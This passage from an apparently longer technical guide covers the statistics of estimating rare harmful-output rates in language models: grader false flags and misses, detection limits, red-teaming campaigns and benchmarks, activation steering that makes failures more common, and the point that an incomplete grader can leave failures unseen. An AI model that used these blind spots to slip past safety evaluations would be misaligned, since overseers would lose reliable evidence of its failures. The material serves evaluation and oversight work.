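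### When there are too few flags for the normal approximation

The 3.29 multiplier assumes that flag counts follow a normal distribution. Small counts more closely follow a Poisson distribution, which is lopsided and cannot go below zero. The next table compares the detection limits under the two distributions when the developer knows f exactly. Each limit is the average number of extra flags that the model's failures must produce.

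| Expected false flags | Normal limit | Exact Poisson limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 32.9 | 36.4 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 107 |

The exact limit is roughly three flags higher than the normal limit in every row. This difference is negligible when the developer expects 1,000 false flags, but it doubles the limit when the developer expects only one. It is reasonable to use exact limits below about 100 expected false flags, because the normal limit is already about 10% too low at that point.

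The rule applies to the benign set as well as the graded batch. With b = 10,000, the benign set yields only about 10 false flags, so the figure of 1 in 860 is rough. If the grader flags exactly 10, the normal formula gives a critical value of about 1,520 flags per million, while an exact test gives about 1,700. A set of 1,000 benign outputs is worse because it has a 37% chance of yielding no false flags. The developer would then estimate f as zero, with no apparent uncertainty, and might take a single flag in a million outputs as proof of failure, even though about 1,000 false flags would be expected.

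A stricter flagging threshold can lower the limit. Suppose it cuts f to 0.001% but also cuts s to 0.5. A million outputs now produce about 10 false flags, so failures have to add 13.1 flags, which takes about 26 failures. If the developer knows f, the limit is 1 in 38,000, compared with 1 in 8,600 before. But such a small f is harder to measure, because 10,000 benign outputs would probably produce no false flags.

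### Showing that a failure rate is below a tolerance

Sometimes the developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is acceptably low. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at least some tolerance α, and the developer certifies the model only if the grader flags too small a share of outputs to fit that assumption. People first label a small random sample of outputs, of which n turn out to be failures and b benign. The developer uses this sample to estimate s and f, then runs the grader on N more outputs.

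A model exactly at the tolerance would have an expected flagged share of α′ = f + (s − f)α. The developer certifies the model if the observed flagged share is below

c = α′ − 1.645·√[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²·s(1 − s)/n + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/b]

The first term under the root is the chance variation in the number of flags. The second comes from uncertainty about s and the third from uncertainty about f, so the test is stricter when there are few human labels.

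The paper's lead figure uses a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs. With these settings, if a grader has s = 0.9 and f = 10%, and 25 of the 100 labelled outputs are failures, then α′ is 30% and c is 25.0%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 18.8%. A developer who knew s and f exactly could certify the model at an estimated rate of 24.1%. Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of statistical power the "oracle gap". Uncertainty about f accounts for 73% of the variance here, uncertainty about s for 24%, and the 10,000 graded outputs for 2%. With the 100 labels alone, the estimated rate would have to be below 17.9% for the model to be certified, so using the grader raises the threshold by less than one percentage point.

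Feng and colleagues tried the test on simulated data and on three public datasets covering toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies. The test wrongly certified bad models about 5% of the time, as intended. It certified more of the good models than a test using only human labels when the grader was accurate, but fewer when the grader was poor.

The theorem allows a false certification rate of 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square roots of N, n and b, which is a weaker guarantee than the finite-sample control the paper describes. In four worked cases from the hate speech data, the investigators estimated f for the same grader from different sets of 25 human labels and got 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. With the 53% estimate, the test certified a model whose true error rate was 41% against a tolerance of 30%. The investigators chose these cases to show the test and the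 human labels disagreeing, so the cases are not typical, but they show how unreliable an estimate of f from 25 labels can be.

None of these error rates is low enough to count as rare. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, with the earlier grader (f = 0.1%, s = 0.9), a million graded outputs, 10,000 benign labels and 100 known failures, c is 0.057%. But a model that never fails would have about 0.1% of its outputs flagged, so the test would certify it only about 9% of the time, when the estimate of f was too high by chance. The test would also certify a model exactly at the tolerance 5% of the time, so the result would be almost worthless. For a perfect model to pass 95% of the time, the tolerance has to be at least 3.29σ/(s − f), which is again the batch detection limit, about 1 in 860.

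The paper says its normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggests using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds. These would make the error rates more trustworthy but would not remove the lower limit on detectable failure rates. An appendix describes another approach, in which the developer assumes ranges for s and f in advance. This helps most with fewer than about 50 labels, though the test may certify unsafe models if an assumed range is wrong. The tightest range in the experiments was within 1% of the true value. For a grader with f = 0.1%, even that much uncertainty could produce 10 unexplained flags per million outputs, as many as a failure rate of about 1 in 90,000 would.

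### How far a grader can stretch a set of human labels

A developer could also use its labels to measure the failure rate directly, without a grader. For rare failures, the condition that Feng and colleagues derive implies that a grader can improve on this only if π is greater than about f/s². With f = 0.1% and s = 0.9, that is about 1 in 800. Below that rate, a flag is more likely to be false than real, and the developer loses more by using labels to measure f than it gains by grading more outputs.

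*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reaches a similar conclusion for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a grader is 90% accurate on both failures and benign outputs, it beats human labels alone only when the failure rate is at least 17%. That minimum falls to about 1% at 99% accuracy and about 0.1% at 99.9%. As a rough rule, the grader improves on human labels alone only if it makes mistakes less often than the model fails.

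The paper's main addition is a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f. In simulations with s = 0.7, f = 10%, 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The simulations varied the failure rate in steps of five percentage points, so the lowest rate above zero was 5%. The paper also uses the method to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, with intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

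The same paper has a rule for dividing labels between failures and benign outputs. For a grader with a 10% miss rate, f = 0.1% and a flagged share of about 0.1%, the rule gives roughly one known failure per 100 benign outputs. That ratio suits measurement, where f is the main source of error. A developer using the grader as a filter needs to know the miss rate, and should put far more of the labeling effort into known failures.

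Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label. The developer takes the share of a large batch that the grader flags, then corrects it by the average difference between human labels and the grader's verdicts on a small random sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this method has a limit. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, n human labels combined with the grader give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, however many outputs the grader reads. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same data can do better, unless it models how verdicts and labels depend on the individual prompt.

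Their best-known result is that the factor cannot exceed two when the grader agrees with the human labels less often than the evaluated model is right. They were thinking of new models more capable than their judges. For a failure grader, though, the condition means that at most half of the flags are real, which is always the case when failures are rare, even with an excellent grader. The table shows the maximum factor for a grader with f = 0.1% and s = 0.9.

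| Failure rate | Share of flags that are real | Most that each label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 5.2 labels |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.7 labels |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 1.08 labels |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 1.008 labels |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the grader improves the estimate by less than 1%. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly contain no failures, so the correction would only subtract the sample's false flags, as a blank measured on 1,000 outputs would. About one sample in 1,000 would include a failure that the grader had missed, which would raise the estimate by 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the true rate.

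Dorner and colleagues tested their theory on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. Using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, and did so only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. Neither benchmark involves rare failures. GPT-4, one of their judges, got 16% of the MMLU questions wrong.

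Prediction-powered inference also has a problem when people label a sample with extra failures in it, which is almost unavoidable when failures are rare because a random sample would contain none. The calculations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* show that a difference in failure rate between the labelled sample and the graded batch biases prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which needs only s and f to be the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is therefore the better choice for rare failures, although s may well differ if the added failures are more obvious than natural ones.

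The newest of these methods is constrained maximum likelihood. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) choose the values of π, s and f that best fit the human labels and the grader's verdicts together, but require s and f to stay within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. This makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

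These savings are useful for ordinary evaluations, but rare failures require improvements of a hundredfold or more. Shen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on failures that are probably common, such as a small classifier's mistakes about toxic comments and unsafe replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Their theory is more informative about rare failures because it shows that errors in the assumed values of f and s bias the estimate in the ratio (1 − π) to π. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an error in f matters about 100,000 times as much as an equal error in s.

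The credible intervals could also cause errors at these rates. If the grader wrongly flags none of 1,000 benign outputs, an equal-tailed 75% interval for the false-positive rate f runs from 0.013% to 0.21%. If the grader then flags 10 outputs in a million, or 0.001%, all 10 could be real failures. But because the method excludes values of f below 0.013%, it would count all 10 as false alarms and estimate the failure rate as zero.

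### Reviewing the flags

Ten flags would take someone a few minutes to read, and even 1,000 are manageable. If a reliable reviewer checks every flag from the original batch of a million outputs and discards the false ones, the developer no longer has to subtract anything. The detection limit is then the failure rate at which the developer would expect three confirmed flags:

3/(s·N) = 3/(0.9 × 1,000,000), or 1 in 300,000

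That limit is about 35 times lower than the one for unreviewed flags when the developer knows f exactly, and about 350 times lower than when the developer estimates f from 10,000 benign outputs. Reviewing 1,000 outputs at random would give a limit of 1 in 330. Reviewing all one million would give 1 in 330,000, hardly better than reviewing the flags alone.

This does not contradict the limit Dorner and colleagues proved, which applies when people label a random sample. Here the grader's verdicts determine which outputs people read, so they focus on the 0.1% of outputs where failures are most concentrated. The developer learns the rate of failures the grader can catch, but still needs a value for s to calculate the full failure rate.

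Review also removes the floor, because f now affects only the number of flags to review. To reach a limit of one in a million, the developer has to grade 3.3 million outputs and have someone review about 3,300 flags. With the stricter threshold (f = 0.001%, s = 0.5), the same limit takes 6 million outputs but only about 60 reviews. When grading is cheap and expert time is scarce, the stricter threshold is clearly better for measurement.

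Reviewers also make mistakes, and confirming false flags raises the limit more than rejecting real failures does. If a reviewer confirms one false flag in 1,000, the developer should expect one false confirmation per million outputs, and the limit rises from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 130,000. If the reviewer confirms 1% of false flags, it rises to about 1 in 69,000. If the reviewer instead rejects a tenth of the real failures, it rises only to 1 in 270,000. It therefore makes sense to have a second person check the few flags that the first reviewer confirms.

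An overestimate of s is harder to notice. If the grader catches 9% of these failures instead of 90%, the true limit is 1 in 30,000, and even a perfect review of the flags would not reveal the difference.

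## What does it prove when no failure is found?

Suppose a developer grades a million outputs, and a reliable reviewer checks every flag and finds no real failures. This result puts an upper bound on the model's failure rate, but it doesn't prove that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

With a grader that never misses, the probability of finding no failures in N independent outputs is (1 − π)^N, or about e^(−Nπ) when π is small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

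e^(−Nπ) = 0.05, so π = −ln 0.05/N ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). For a million outputs, the bound is 3 per million. If the true rate were higher, the batch would have had less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on how likely the developer thought failures were beforehand. For a different error level α, the 3 becomes −ln α, so a 99% bound is 4.6/N. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility in the error level for small safety trials.

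*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. For a grader, the answer to that question is the sensitivity. Confirmed flags occur at a rate of sπ, so a clean result bounds sπ at 3/N, and

Upper bound on π ≈ 3/(s·N)

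At s = 0.9, the upper bound for a million outputs is 3.3 per million, or 1 in 300,000. This equals the detection limit for reviewed flags in the previous section. The developer uses the detection limit to plan a batch and the upper bound to interpret a batch in which no failure is found.

England's REACT study of coronavirus infections made the same correction for misses. According to its protocol, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the investigators planned about 476 tests in each local authority and assumed a sensitivity of 65% because people would swab themselves. If all 476 tests in an area were negative, they could exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. The rule of three would give 3/(0.65 × 476), or 0.97%. The 1.2% figure matches a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only 2.5% error at the upper end and so uses 3.7 instead of 3.

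When an evaluation finds no failures, AI developers often report that result without an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930, or 1 in 750 if the evaluation caught only 80% of cases.

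### Surveys for freedom from disease

Veterinarians face this problem when they have to show that a herd or a shipment of animals is free of an infection. Their tests miss some infected animals, and the population is often small enough that the sample is a large part of it. Cameron and Baldock published a method in 1998 that allows for both. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade* gives their full formula, which also covers false positives. If follow-up tests eliminate those, the chance of a clean survey is

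P(no positives) = Σ P(sample contains y infected animals) × (1 − s)^y

where the sum runs over every possible y. Each infected animal in the sample has to escape detection, which accounts for the power of y.

That paper's example is a consignment of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. If an inspector swabs 50 of them using a test with 80% sensitivity, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains no infected animals. Including cases where the test misses every infected animal in the sample, the chance of a clean survey is 21%. For 50 animals from a very large population with the same prevalence, that chance would be 30%. If the inspector swabs all 100, the survey is clean only if the test misses all three infected animals, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%.

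The small-population version applies when a developer makes a claim about a fixed set of outputs, such as last month's logs. If the grader has read every output, there is no sampling error, and the only remaining source of error is the grader's misses. If the log contains one failure, the grader will miss it with probability m. To be 95% confident that the log contains no failures, the developer therefore needs a miss rate of 5% or less. A claim about future outputs concerns a practically unlimited population, so the bound is 3/(s·N) again.

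Vets choose a design prevalence, and if a survey finds no cases, they can say that the true prevalence is below it. They do not usually try to prove that the prevalence is exactly zero. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes this claim as 95% confidence that the prevalence is below the stated level. For a design prevalence of 1% in a large population, vets need to test about 300 animals if the test is perfect and 375 if its sensitivity is 80%.

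*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains why these surveys usually assume no false positives. When an infection is absent or rare, vets investigate every positive until they confirm it or rule it out, much as a reviewer does with a grader's flags. The review distinguishes the chance that a survey detects an infection that is present from the probability that the population is free of it. The second also depends on how likely the vets thought the infection was before the survey. If they were 90% sure it was present, a clean survey with a 95% chance of detection makes them only 69% sure that it is absent.

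A design prevalence is also easier to justify for an infection than for a model failure. A contagious disease in a herd tends to spread, so vets can argue that it would soon exceed 1%. Model failures do not generally spread from one output to another, so a failure rate of one in a billion could stay that low indefinitely. A clean batch can therefore support a claim that failures are rarer than some limit, but seldom that they are absent.

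### When the sensitivity is uncertain too

To use the bound 3/(s·N), the developer has to estimate s from known failures. If the grader has caught all 59 of 59 known failures, the 95% lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/59), or about 95%. With N at one million, the formula then gives 3.2 per million. But each of the two bounds has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be nearly 10%.

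One solution is to split the 5% error between the two estimates, with 2.5% for each:

- Lower bound on s: 0.025^(1/59) = 0.939
- Upper bound on sπ: −ln 0.025/1,000,000 = 3.69 per million
- Upper bound on π: 3.69/0.939 = 3.9 per million

If the grader were known to be perfect, the bound would be 3.0 per million. Most of the increase over that figure comes from the stricter error level, not from doubt about the grader. An uneven split, with 4.5% for the failure rate and 0.5% for the sensitivity, lowers the bound to 3.4 per million, but the developer has to choose the split before seeing the results.

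With an even split, the bound is 5.3 per million if the grader caught 10 of 10 known failures and 6.6 per million if it caught 9 of 10. Even a small validation set gives a usable bound, as long as its failures resemble the ones the developer worries about.

Finding no failures proves much less if the grader might always miss the kind of failure in question. If there is a 10% chance of this, the grader has at least a 10% chance of reporting no failures, however often the model fails. No batch is then large enough to give a 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate.

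### Kaur's evidential ceiling

A clean result is strong evidence only if an unsafe model would have been unlikely to produce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, measures this strength with a likelihood ratio. She compares an elevated failure rate, p, with an acceptable rate, rp, where r is usually 0.5 because safety reports often claim to have halved a risk. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is

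Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

To update the odds that the model has the elevated rate, the developer multiplies them by Λ. With 520 prompts, p = 1 in 1,000 and r = 0.5, the ratio Λ is 0.77. Even odds would become 0.77 to 1, so the probability of the elevated rate would fall only from 50% to 44%.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a testing budget as the largest shift that one result can produce within that budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest result in favour of safety is a clean one. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, the developer needs a clean result on at least −ln τ/[p(1 − r)] prompts. The table gives her figures for r = 0.5.

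| Effect on the odds of the elevated rate | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last row. The rule of three is a special case of the formula, with r = 0 and τ = 0.05. It compares the elevated rate with a rate of zero, which is easier than distinguishing the elevated rate from half that rate.

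If a benchmark can have at most N_max independent prompts, the formula implies that a clean result cannot meet the standard for any failure rate below −ln τ/[N_max(1 − r)]. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts and a standard that requires only halving the odds, this limit is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

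The 100,000 figure is an assumption, and it is low for automated grading. The boundary falls to 1 in 720,000 with a million independent outputs, and to 1 in 720 million with a billion. Reviewed flags from a large deployment could therefore provide evidence about rates that Kaur places out of reach, though outputs that share a template or a user provide less evidence than independent ones.

Kaur audited eight public evaluation suites against these standards. She counted the prompts in each suite and assumed the failure rates. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 73.1% chance that the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, will produce no harmful output. The chance is 59.4% for AdvBench, a similar set with 520 prompts. Getting it below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. At a true rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven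 of the eight suites have at least that many. One suite tests whether models refuse safe requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so neither measures harmful output. The audit therefore shows what suites of these sizes could establish, and these particular suites may establish less.

Comparing two models is harder than bounding one model's failure rate. The suites had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

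The preprint claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure provides 2.8, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. But both results favour the safer hypothesis in this example. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure suggests a lower rate. A single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 1 in 375. At 1 in 100,000, a single failure provides almost exactly one bit of evidence against the model, and a clean result provides 0.004 bits in its favour.

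#### What the scoring rule leaves out

Kaur's theorems apply to any fixed scoring rule, but p is the failure rate measured under that rule, so the developer still has to relate it to the true rate. If a grader catches 80% of failures (s = 0.8), a true rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes a measured rate of 1 in 1,250. AdvBench's 520 prompts then provide about as much evidence as 416 would with a grader that catches every failure. At that true rate, the chance of finding no failures on AdvBench rises from 59% to 66%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate after such a result rises from 1 in 174 to 1 in 139.

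Kaur points out that a stricter judge, one that also flags borderline responses, can lift a category above the boundary by raising p. But a clean result would then be strong evidence that borderline responses are rare, while the upper bound on the rate of severe ones would still be about 3/n at best.

A grader's misses weaken the evidence from a clean result more when the test is a skilled attack. Kaur extends the formula to red-teaming campaigns, in which people or models adapt their attempts to the target's earlier responses, and counts each campaign as one trial. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If each successful campaign produces one harmful output and the grader misses 20% of them, the apparent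 success rates fall to 72% and 8%, and an apparently failed campaign cuts the odds only 3.3-fold.

Kaur recommends estimating the first of those success rates with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If developers score the control with the same grader, the measured success rate will reflect the grader's misses. They still have to assume that the grader does equally well on the model under test.

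### Importance sampling

A clean batch would need 3 billion outputs to bound a failure rate at one in a billion. Importance sampling can estimate such rates from far fewer samples by making failures artificially common and then correcting for it:

1. Choose a proposal, an altered version of the inputs or the model that produces failures much more often.
2. Draw samples from the proposal and identify the failures.
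3. Weight each failure by its original probability divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of samples.

Suppose the proposal makes every failure 100,000 times as likely. If 100 out of 1,000 samples are failures, each failure has a weight of 0.00001, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

Wu and Hilton tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using very small language models with one, two or four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. For each of eight kinds of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random samples to find the true rates, then selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls, usually too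 few for ordinary sampling to find a single failure.

Wu and Hilton altered the inputs in two ways. One method made tokens more common if they pushed the model towards the target, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together. For comparison, they also tried methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculate how often it would produce the target, without needing to find an input that does.

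Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, though far from precise. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.62 for guessing the best constant. An estimate nearly four times too low, or eleven times too high, would have a loss of 1.48. A correction fitted to other tokens with known rates improved even these scores. The investigators used it partly because the methods often gave raw estimates of zero.

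An estimate of zero from importance sampling is harder to interpret than a batch of ordinary samples with no failures. The rule of three does not apply, because the samples came from the proposal distribution and the weights of the missing failures are unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for inputs often find none that trigger the rarest targets, so their estimates are zero. It proposes splitting the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. Six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

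#### Altering the model's outputs

Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and alter the model. They subtract the model's average internal activity on safe examples from its average on unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the weights stable, they can mix the altered model with the original or switch back to the original partway through a response. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings.

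Testing one response per query can miss failures that appear with repeated sampling. On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, the judge found at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. But that percentage depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 benign responses would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed.

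Small changes in wording also changed the estimated probability of harm. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was about one in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence about other ways of asking the same thing.

The main danger in importance sampling is a proposal that rarely produces some of the failures that matter, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. A failure that the original model produces fairly often but the proposal almost never does has a huge weight. If the sample misses it, the estimate is far too low, and if it appears once, the estimate can be far too high.

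Reichherzer and colleagues found both effects in 2026 when they estimated how often a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code. Fine-tuning had made the failures rare, so they reversed and exaggerated the change it had made to the model's word probabilities. They used a scan that needs no labels to choose how far to go, then labelled a single batch of 1,024 outputs, from which they calculated both an importance-sampling estimate and an extrapolation. For the extrapolation, they measured how quickly the failure rate was changing at that point and followed a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the original model.

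Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. Importance sampling worked well on short expressions, where each failure took a single form, but was sometimes badly wrong on longer programs. For one task with a true rate of about 1 in 8,000, two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while the extrapolation was 31% too high. The altered model's batch contained none of the failing programs found by direct sampling. The 95% interval for one of those low estimates ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so it did not reflect the size of the error. Extrapolation also made large errors, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high.

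Other work tries to avoid a separate proposal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem likely to end in a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

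#### Grader errors in the estimate

When a grader identifies the failures, importance sampling estimates the share of the original model's outputs that the grader would flag. That share is still sπ + f(1 − π), so false positives distort the estimate as much as they do in ordinary sampling. In the example above, the 100 real failures had tiny weights, but a benign output has a weight of about 1, so a single false flag among the 1,000 samples would raise the estimate from one in a million to about one in 1,000.

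A reviewer can prevent this by checking the flags, since there are only about 100. The estimate then becomes sπ, and the developer divides by s to correct it, as with the rule of three. This s has to be the grader's sensitivity to the original model's failures. If an altered model's failures are more blatant, the grader may catch a larger share of them, so its sensitivity on the batch could overstate s.

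Reichherzer and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they could identify insecure code with a parser or by running tests, but few severe failures are that easy to recognise. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a failure such as buggy code by whether GPT-4 classifies the code as buggy. This gives the estimation method a precise target, but bugs that GPT-4 misses would not count as failures.

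### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries instead, using each query's own probability p of producing a failure. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test set may not contain them. The method uses the worst queries in the test set to predict how bad the worst ones in deployment will be:

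1. Estimate p for each query in a test set drawn from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives the expected worst query out of n.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 queries, the worst has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst has one of 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the tenth worst query and the worst. If this trend holds, it shrinks by another third, to 2.67, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and to 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. That last query would have a failure probability of about 1 in 60, although no query in the test set exceeded 1 in 10,000.

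The test covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was larger, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-point method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

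Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. A smaller test sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and checked for a keyword. Its forecasts were much closer, with an average error of about 1.5-fold. But the method uses only ten points to draw a line that may extend over several orders of magnitude, and the largest simulated deployment had only 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that deployment queries would resemble test queries, but attackers have good reason to make them different.

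Estimating p by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, which importance sampling can reduce. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods on 7,725 paraphrased requests, and used estimates from 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk in the rest fairly accurately. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that this kind of forecasting works better on them. It splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment.

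If the grader in the example misses 20% of failures on every query, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries falls by only about 15%. False flags do more harm, and they lower the forecast, although they usually make failure estimates too high. With f = 0.1% and no review, the two test queries would appear to have failure probabilities of 0.11% and 0.10%. The line through them is almost flat, so it predicts about 1 in 760 for the worst of 100,000 queries instead of 1 in 60, and the developer would underestimate the risk about twelvefold.

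In practice f also varies between queries, so the ten highest values may belong to the queries on which the grader raises the most false alarms. The keyword check, for example, flags a safety warning that mentions the keyword but misses useful instructions that avoid it. Reviewing the flags would remove the safety warnings from the top ten. But if the grader misses every failure that a certain kind of query produces, those queries will have a measured probability of zero, and the forecast will leave them out however dangerous they are.

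## How many known failures are needed to bound the miss rate?

To measure how often a grader misses failures, a developer needs n known failures that people identified without relying on the grader. If the grader misses k of them, k/n estimates its miss rate m. Even a perfect score on a small set, such as the smallest of MagicSchool's test sets, is weak evidence that m is low, so the developer also needs an upper bound on m.

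### The exact bound

If the grader misses each failure independently with probability m, the chance of k or fewer misses is

P(k or fewer misses) = Σ C(n, i)·m^i·(1 − m)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i failures out of n. This probability falls as m rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which it equals 5%. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because the bound is too low at most 5% of the time for any n and any m.

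The normal approximation is as unreliable for small numbers of misses as it is for small numbers of flags. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects it for this reason in tests of control software for machines. In one of the paper's simulations, a driving policy failed in 4.51% of 10,000 episodes, which was under the 5% tolerance, but it did not pass because its Clopper–Pearson upper bound was 5.03%.

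If the grader misses none of the n known failures, the formula reduces to (1 − m)^n = 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate m is below a limit L, the developer needs n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − L). *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the general formula for any confidence level. The table shows the number of known failures needed for 95% confidence.

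| Misses, k | m below 5% | m below 1% | m below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The first row is roughly 3/L, as in the rule of three. The first miss raises the number of known failures needed by nearly 60%, and each later miss adds less.

A good grader can easily fail the smallest of these tests, which allow no misses. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to calculate the chance of passing from the true error rate before collecting any data. A grader that misses 1% of failures has a 55% chance of catching all 59 known failures in the smallest test for showing that m is below 5%. With 153 known failures, it can miss three and still pass, which raises its chance of passing to 93%. A grader that misses 0.5% of failures has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 in the smallest test for showing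 that m is below 1%. A sensible plan therefore uses more known failures than the minimum in the first row, so that the grader can miss a few and still pass.

### Why benign outputs do not count

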